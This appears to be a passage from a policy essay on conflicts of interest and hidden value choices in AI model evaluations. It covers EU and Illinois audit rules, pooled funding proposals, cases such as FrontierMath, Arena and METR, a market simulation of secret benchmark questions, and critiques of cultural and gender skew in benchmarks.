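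The regulation doesn't include the ban Uuk wanted on evaluators joining an AI company within a year of their appointment. An expert who hopes for a job at a developer could therefore evaluate its model and start work there a few months later. The regulation is stricter about outside experts whom a company hires to read the Commission's confidential file on it. For three years after the investigation, they must report any job they take with that company or its competitors.

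The regulation also doesn't require anyone to publish an evaluation's findings. Uuk asked for summaries with trade secrets removed, so that journalists, researchers and the European Parliament could judge whether the Commission was doing its job. Without them, the public could learn less than it did from METR's work at Anthropic, even if the Commission's experts see more than METR did. The Commission can still act on unpublished findings by fining a developer or keeping a model off the market, which METR cannot do.

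### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the state's AI safety law and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, California and New York require companies only to describe how they use outside assessors.

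The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat normally do. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists some protections that were in the bill before the governor signed it: the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must get access to reasonably necessary material. The rule on financial interests would probably stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic, because the two are business partners.

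An auditor paid a fixed fee still has reason to fear losing next year's contract. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from a developer and has a 90% chance of being hired again after a mild report, but a 50% chance after a harsh one. The harsh report costs it $800,000 in expected income from the next year alone. Gujarat's new rules removed that loss because the factory had no say in who audited it next.

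The law also limits what the auditor examines. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, each developer writes its own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the plan. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass by following it, so a clean audit doesn't show that a model is safe. The audit is still useful, because METR and others have had to rely on companies' goodwill to learn whether they keep their promises.

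The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the unredacted report. The developer must keep that version for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterwards, so a court might eventually see it. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator received the full readings and could act on them at once. The penalties in Illinois are also modest for the companies concerned, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Carahsoft.

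### Industry practice and voluntary standards

Where no law applies, developers decide most of these questions themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents them, says its members engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. This protects trade secrets and dangerous details, but the developer decides what is necessary. The Forum also accepts that a developer's own staff can do some open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. These staff may well find mistakes, but they have the same employer as the people whose work they check.

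| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator may see | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Not fixed | Whatever is adequate for the test | The developer's summary |
| The Commission's own evaluations | The Commission | The Commission | Up to everything an employee can see | No duty to publish |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Reasonably necessary material | A summary and a redacted report |
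| Frontier Model Forum's practices | The developer | No settled model | The minimum necessary | No fixed rule |

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The checklist in the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard covers only current employment, so someone who left OpenAI a month earlier could answer "No". Under the Commission's rules, that person's old contract would count but wouldn't necessarily disqualify them. Evaluators know better than most lawmakers which ties are common in their field, but they have an interest in a standard that their own staff and donors can meet.

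Governments have concentrated on how evaluations are done. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies, including those of the United States, Britain, Kenya and Singapore. Its *Best Practice* advises outside evaluators on automated tests but doesn't deal with who should choose or pay them. Some of its advice would still make it harder for a biased evaluator to skew the results. It recommends that the evaluator adjust its instructions to the model using only one set of questions, usually 70–80% of the total, and take the published score from a separate set that it hasn't looked at. The evaluator then can't try twenty versions of the instructions and report the one that happened to give the result its client wanted.

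The Network also considers it good practice for evaluators to write down their planned experiments and draft their reports before testing. If an evaluator deposited that plan with an outside body, readers could see which planned tests were missing from the report. The plan wouldn't reveal tests that the developer had persuaded the evaluator to leave out of it.

### A fund that all developers pay into

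*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million each for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. The paper compares these amounts with the fees that large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to reduce the legal risk when competitors pool their money. Anthropic also favours pooled funding, according to its announcement about Accenture.

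Cost is a weak objection at that scale. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so two or three large contributions could support several organisations of its size. A harder problem is that developers could influence the fund. If five companies spent $100 billion, $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion, the fund would receive $150 million a year, a third of it from the largest company. If membership were voluntary, that company could threaten to leave after a harsh report, and the fund's managers might start to prefer assessors who don't provoke such threats. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, which would give developers a strong say in the fund's original rules.

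Gujarat's central fund avoided this problem because the researchers raised the money and the factories paid nothing into it. A legal levy would come closer to that independence than voluntary contributions, since a company couldn't stop paying because it disliked a report. Lawmakers could also require the fund to assign qualified assessors at random, so that its managers had less opportunity to pick friendly ones.

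Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors who work with a single company. Rotation is sensible, but Gujarat's three-year limit did little to keep reports honest while factories could still choose the next auditor. Koivula and Tlaie also propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. This may matter more than rotation, because it is the only part of their plan that directly addresses a developer's power to shut an evaluator out.

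### Auditing the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

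Each audit would also carry one of four "assurance levels". At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company tells it. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, according to the paper. The label would help readers, who now have to work through a long report to find out how much of it the evaluator verified.

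The paper also recommends an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that the United States set up in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. That body decides who may do such audits, investigates auditors and fines them. The non-profit could check AI auditors as the engineering colleges checked auditors in Gujarat, if it repeated some of their work instead of only inspecting their paperwork. To do so, it would need its own access to the developer, which would have to trust a second group of outsiders with its secrets.

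Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI helped write the paper, and some of these organizations would probably get more work if audits became standard. The staff's practical experience is valuable, but they are better placed to judge what auditors need than whether the benefits justify the cost.

Strict rules on independence are also hard to meet because experts are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few people combine technical knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biological weapons. Many of these people have worked for a developer, so a long waiting period would exclude some of the best candidates. Uuk suggests a compromise for the EU. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from a developer, provided they had no current ties. After that, a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months would disqualify them. This would give the field time to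 train more people, but the least independent evaluators would set the precedents that later ones follow.

### Supervised exams and disclosure of ties

PeerBench, a proposal from 2025, applies the rules of a school exam to benchmarks. Models would take the test in a sealed environment under supervision. The organisers would regularly replace questions and publish them only after use, and a community of contributors would govern the test. This would stop a developer from seeing the questions in advance, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, or from publishing only its best attempt. But either developers would have to let their models run on computers they don't control, or the supervisors would have to trust the developers' computers. A sealed exam also can't show whether a company monitors its AI agents or has skipped a safety test.

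Audit cards, another proposal from 2025, would be simpler to introduce. An evaluator would attach a standard form to its report, stating who did the work, what ties they had to the developer, what access they received and who reviewed the results. OpenAI ran the test behind its first FrontierMath score, 25%, and owned the questions. With an audit card, reporters could have included both facts in the same story as the score, instead of learning them a month later.

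But a card doesn't change the evaluator's incentives. In Gujarat, everyone already knew that factories hired and paid their auditors. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable, so the regulator gave them little more than a formal review. The auditors kept reporting pollution just below the limit.

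## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below shows who made, paid for and published the evaluations in the seven cases. Its last column separates demonstrated distortions from those that critics have only alleged.

| Case | Who wrote the test | Who paid | Who could see the items | Who chose what to publish | Tie in question | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI and contributing mathematicians | OpenAI | Epoch, and OpenAI for most problems | OpenAI and Epoch, each for its own results | Sponsorship | Training on the problems alleged, not shown |
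| Arena | Visitors ask the questions; Arena sets the rules | Investors and, since 2025, companies on the ranking | Developers, for conversations from their private tests | Arena, but developers can withdraw private versions | Customers, ownership | Shown for Llama 4; size of the general effect disputed |
| SWE-bench | University researchers; OpenAI revised it | Research grants; OpenAI for its revision | Everyone | Each developer for its own scores; OpenAI for its audits | Authorship | Faulty tasks and contamination shown; favouritism not shown |
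| Humanity's Last Exam | Nearly 1,000 contributors, for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | The Center and Scale | Everyone, except for a secret set | The makers and each developer | Customers, ownership | Wrong answers shown; favouritism not shown |
| GDPval and the Remote Labor Index | Professionals, for OpenAI; freelancers, whose work the Center and Scale selected | The makers | The makers; the public for 220 GDPval tasks | The makers, later also developers | Authorship, customers | None shown; GDPval's first results favoured a rival |
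| Political bias tests | OpenAI, Anthropic and CAISI | The two companies; US taxpayers | The evaluators; everyone for Anthropic's prompts | The evaluators | Authorship, policy | Alleged, not shown |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, partly with Anthropic's own index | METR's donors; Anthropic gave free tokens | METR and Anthropic | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Access | Missing evidence shown; a distorted conclusion not shown |

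Nobody has shown that an evaluator in these cases falsified a score. The documented problems came from testing a different version of a model, memorised solutions, wrong answer keys and removing evidence. We can't tell from these cases how often conflicts of interest distort evaluations, because the table could not include undisclosed ties. Broader comparisons give mixed results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research in which outside evaluations often produced substantially lower scores than developers had reported, whereas Epoch AI found close agreement on the science test GPQA.

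### Which remedy fits which conflict

A sponsor can learn what is in a test before its competitors do. Disclosure lets readers discount the sponsor's score, but the sponsor keeps its advantage unless somebody else owns the questions. If the sponsor already has most of the questions, comparing its score on those with its score on held-back questions, like Epoch's, can help show whether it has used the ones it has.

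A company that writes an evaluation itself gains similar knowledge without paying an outsider, so a common fund for evaluators would not help. Publishing the tasks and the list of faulty ones would. Competitors could also help choose which tasks to audit. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each nominated 50 SWE-bench tasks that their models had failed, engineers would look for faults that had hurt any of the three companies, not only OpenAI.

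An evaluator that sells to the companies it ranks has an interest in rules that please them. Equal limits on private testing would address this more directly than a fund, which could pay for independent audits but would not stop developers from buying Arena's commercial service. Arena and Scale could also publish the share of their income that comes from each company they test. The Gujarat reforms best fit a related case, where a company hires an evaluator to take measurements that a second evaluator can repeat.

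Conflicts of interest are harder to address when they come from shared investors than when they come from employees' shares. An employee who holds shares in a developer can sell them or stay out of the evaluation, but an investor in both Arena and Anthropic doesn't run any tests and so has no testing role to give up. Arena could instead keep its investors out of decisions about the ranking's rules and publish their stakes in ranked companies.

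Funding does little to improve evaluators' access, since the company controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or pays one, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out. A regulator with the power to demand records could change that. Without one, an independent board that receives the unredacted report could at least check what the company redacted.

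Conflicts of interest over policy call for almost the opposite approach, since a regulator or other public body may itself have the conflict. Esposito and Zhang propose publicly funded evaluation institutes that the law would insulate from the companies they test. CAISI's place in the Commerce Department suggests that such institutes would need protection from ministers too. Joint tests by governments with different interests would also help, especially if the tests included questions whose answers might embarrass each government.

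### A simulation of secret questions

Several of these remedies depend on keeping test questions secret. Dave and colleagues built a computer simulation to explore how secrecy affects the whole AI market. Their funders include Schmidt Sciences, which is also a donor to METR. The simulation has six developers, an evaluator, a news outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of users. Language models make decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders, such as how to divide a budget between research and safety. The users and the news outlet follow fixed rules. Each run lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month.

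Every developer's system has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working independently on long tasks. A benchmark's score is a weighted average of these abilities, plus some random error. A user's satisfaction is also a weighted average, but its weights reflect what that user needs. Leaving out the random error, the gap between score and satisfaction is

*g* = Σ *wₖcₖ* − Σ *nₖcₖ*,

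where *cₖ* is the system's level of ability *k*, *wₖ* is the weight the benchmark gives it, and *nₖ* is the weight users give it. The simulation compares each benchmark mainly with the users whose needs are closest to it. A positive gap means that the score promises more than those users get.

Dave and colleagues compared a market where all 13 benchmarks were public with one where all were secret. In the runs with language models, secrecy narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In a simpler version where all decisions followed fixed rules, secrecy narrowed the gap on nine.

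The three exceptions occur because the secret questions test a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. Suppose a system scores 80 on reasoning and 50 on knowledge, and a public clinical test gives knowledge 65% of the weight and reasoning 35%. The system scores 60.5. If the secret questions give knowledge only 55%, it scores 63.5, although it is no better at medicine. If doctors' satisfaction is 55, the gap between the score and their satisfaction grows from 5.5 to 8.5. On a test of something the system does unusually well, a similar shift would lower its score and usually bring it closer to what users experience.

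The pattern disappeared when the secret questions had exactly the same mix as the public ones. Each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of runs, about as often as chance would suggest. The simulation therefore tests the effect of secret questions that measure something different more than the effect of secrecy itself. Evaluators could check real tests for this problem. For example, the makers of Humanity's Last Exam could compare models' results by subject on the public and secret questions. If models that are strong in mathematics did relatively better on the secret questions in every subject, those questions might favor reasoning over knowledge.

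Dave and colleagues call the simulation a source of hypotheses because nobody can check it against a real market, where a system's true abilities and its users' true satisfaction aren't directly observable. It can suggest when secrecy might backfire, but not how often it does. The researchers chose many of the numbers themselves, including the weights of every benchmark, and those choices affect the outcome. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set of benchmarks, the gaps in clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. When they counted only users who cared mostly about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks changed from narrowing to widening or the reverse. The language models may also repeat familiar business stories from their training data instead of reasoning about a new situation.

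The researchers also tried a version in which developers pay the evaluator for early access to new tests and for extra attempts, of which only the best counts. This resembles Arena's private testing. The average gap widened slightly in both runs with language models. Market concentration fell in those runs but rose in 30 rule-based ones, and neither change was clear enough to rule out chance. The researchers have also outlined, but not run, a study of whether a sponsor mainly buys an advantage or mainly signals that it takes a problem seriously, with FrontierMath as the real example.

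Dave and colleagues conclude that, under these assumptions, no set of benchmarks is neutral, because the choice of tests determines which abilities developers improve. That choice is a visible table of weights in the simulation, but in real evaluations it may be spread over many people and documents.

### How a choice can disappear into a score

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that numbers make evaluations look objective and draw attention away from the people and incentives behind them. Abdu and Jacobs say companies and governments add to this effect by talking about evaluations as if they were technical standards. According to NIST, a standard is an agreed way of doing something that experts develop and a recognised body usually approves, whereas anyone can publish a benchmark without such agreement. Abdu and Jacobs worry that decisions about privacy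 or civil rights therefore pass from specialists in those subjects to AI specialists, without the public debate that a new law would receive.

Tests for toxic language show how this can happen. Branford and Kraft describe how RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark, relies on Google's Perspective API to judge what models write. Perspective gives each text a score between 0 and 1. The following example is hypothetical, but each step corresponds to a decision someone has to make in such a test.

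Ten people rate the message "You were bloody useless on Saturday, same time next week?" Six call it toxic, and four recognise it as a joke between teammates. Software trained on many such ratings gives similar messages a score of about 0.6. The makers of a benchmark set the cut-off at 0.5, so the message counts as toxic, though it wouldn't at 0.7. They report the share of a model's answers that score above the cut-off. Another group includes the benchmark in a larger set of tests for responsible AI, and a company announces that its model is toxic in only 3% of cases. A school that buys the model sees the 3% but not the raters' disagreement, and it can't tell whether its pupils would have found the message toxic.

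The raters may have had little say either. Branford and Kraft cite research finding that close supervision and strict instructions tend to make annotators' labels reflect the client's views. They also note that Perspective is about to close. Evaluators will then have to choose a replacement, and scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

Measuring accuracy can also involve choices of this kind. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), which examines the accuracy requirement in the EU's AI Act, identifies four: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data count as representative, and what score is good enough. Suppose 100 of 1,000 online comments are abusive. Filter A catches 90 of them but wrongly removes 90 harmless comments, so it is right 90% of the time. Filter B catches 50 and wrongly removes 20, so it is right 93% of the time. A company that picks B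 for its higher accuracy will protect more harmless speech but leave more people exposed to abuse, and it can't tell from the accuracy figures whether that is the right decision.

Evaluators also make many decisions with no obvious political content at every stage of running a benchmark, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains. A reader looking for the disagreement about toxicity would have to pick it out from dozens of technical settings. This is the most plausible way complexity could hide a political choice, because it requires no secrecy or bad intentions.

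### Missing definitions and a Western, male default

The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues suggests how much room there is for such choices. About 59% of the benchmarks either did not define what they measured or used a definition that was open to dispute. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the test measured what they said it did.

Researchers can disagree about what "reasoning" means for purely scientific reasons, so the 59% is not a count of hidden political choices. A definition of "harmlessness" depends more on values, and Bean and colleagues found that tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as people want, often had contested definitions of this kind. The figures are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out GDPval, Humanity's Last Exam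 and the companies' tests for political bias.

Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, read the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks and used Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to help analyse the people and places mentioned in 20 of the datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 56% of the locations were in the United States and 9% in the United Kingdom. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", and 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers".

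These skews have different origins. BoolQ's questions came from Google searches, so its emphasis on the United States may accurately reflect what people who search in English want to know. The political choice was to treat those searches as representative of general knowledge. CommonsenseQA's question writers invented most of the people in their questions, so they weren't following a source when they made so many of them men.

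Kraft and colleagues could not test whether the writers' backgrounds caused the skews, because too few papers describe the writers. Of the 29 benchmarks that used human annotators, 17 came with no information about who the annotators were, and none came with their age, gender or ethnicity. The analysis of occupations seems less reliable than the rest, because GSM8K's school mathematics problems mostly use ordinary first names, and the software that links names to a database may have matched some of them to famous people.

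A benchmark's label can also suggest broader coverage than the test has. Baack and colleagues examined the five most popular tests in a category they call "general knowledge application". The makers of these tests write about knowledge or reasoning in general, but most of the questions concern science, technology and especially mathematics. A company that reports such a score as "general knowledge" can leave out history without saying that it considers history less important.

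### The structural injustice argument in The Benchmark Trap

Branford and Kraft, the second of whom also led the study of question-answering benchmarks, argue that such choices add up to an injustice. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described five forms of oppression, and find four of them in AI benchmarking:

- **Exploitation:** Many researchers work to raise scores on popular tests, but large companies are best placed to turn the improvements into products.
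- **Marginalisation:** Researchers who lack computing power, or who work on languages with few speakers, get little recognition from rankings designed around other work.
- **Powerlessness:** Skilled researchers can compete on a benchmark without being able to change its terms, and users have to accept scores they can't check.
- **Cultural imperialism:** The standards of one group come to look like neutral standards for everyone.

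In Young's account, an injustice is structural when it results from many people following normal rules, without anyone intending harm. A graduate student uses a popular test because reviewers expect it, a company trains for the test because customers ask about it, and a journalist reports the score because readers recognise it. Branford and Kraft add a distinction from the philosopher Maeve McKeown, who calls a structural injustice avoidable if powerful participants could change the structure but don't. They place benchmarking in this category because large companies have the money and influence to change it.

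SWE-bench supports part of this argument, because OpenAI's decisions affected the test's use far more than those of the university researchers who built it. "Exploitation" fits less well, since the researchers gained citations, influence and new funders. One large company also could not have changed reporting practice alone, since Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI had advised everyone to stop. But each company could easily have added a test of bias to its own announcements, and in 2025 none of the 11 developers that Baack and colleagues studied did so.

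Branford and Kraft also argue that Western benchmarks discourage developers from collecting knowledge about other regions, because doing so would not raise their scores. This is plausible for a small laboratory with one paper to publish, but a company with customers in India or Brazil has other reasons to collect such data. Researchers could test the argument by tracking models' knowledge of several countries over time and checking whether it improves fastest for the countries with the most questions in popular benchmarks, after allowing for how much text about each country is available.

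They want local evaluations that regulators repeat regularly and whose criteria affected people can dispute. A Nairobi advice centre would learn more from a test of tenancy law written by Kenyan lawyers and tenants than from a global score for legal reasoning. But the test would be little use for comparing models across countries, and someone would have to pay for a similar one in each country.

### Bad measurement, lack of money or unread documents

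A simpler explanation for many of these problems is that AI researchers are not yet good at measurement. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 27% took at least some of their questions from whatever data were easy to get. The school competition AIME has a flaw that politics doesn't explain. Its problems are meant for students without calculators, so they use numbers that are easy to handle, and a model that does well may still fail with larger ones. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the researchers stress that such problems are fixable.

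But poor technique alone would not make so many datasets lean towards the same countries and the same sex. Better technique would not fully correct the lean either, because someone still has to decide what a dataset should represent. Suppose a careful statistician wants 1,000 questions that represent world knowledge. If each country's share is proportional to its population, about 350 questions will concern India or China. If the statistician samples from English Wikipedia or from paying customers' requests, the number will probably be much lower, even though all three samples could be statistically perfect.

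Lack of money helps explain who is missing from the field. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that all twelve African evaluation projects it studied ran on temporary resources, such as research grants and free credits from AI providers. It treats this short-term funding as a problem in itself, not just a sign of too little money. Tight budgets also encourage researchers to reuse old data. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other areas of research, which makes it harder to trace who made them and why.

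Money can't be the whole explanation, though, because well-funded tests also involve political choices. OpenAI could afford experienced professionals for GDPval, but it still had to decide whether to count unpaid care. Some omissions would also have cost nothing to correct. Of the 30 benchmarks that Kraft and colleagues studied, 29 were entirely in English, but only 12 of the papers named the language.

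The third possibility is that evaluators publish their choices but few people read them, which is clearly true in some cases. The GPQA paper says that its questions are not a representative sample of the questions that arise in scientific work, and that the question writers tended to call scientists "he". Companies nevertheless use GPQA as a general measure of ability. OpenAI listed GDPval's limitations at length, and Anthropic published the instructions for its political bias test, so it would be unfair to call these choices hidden.

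Other choices are not documented at all. Seventeen papers didn't describe their annotators, and Reuel and colleagues found that nearly all public results lacked test settings. Complexity doesn't explain the most serious gaps in the seven cases either. Epoch's first paper left out OpenAI because a contract required it, and METR's report lacks evidence because Anthropic removed it, but one sentence could have stated both facts.

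Researchers could measure how much complexity matters by showing buyers the same score and benchmark name with and without a short note on who wrote the benchmark, what it leaves out and how it marks answers. If the note changed which model people chose, leaderboards could print one beside every score. Readers would have learned from such a note that GPQA is mostly physics and chemistry, but they would not have learned who owned FrontierMath unless OpenAI had agreed to disclose it.
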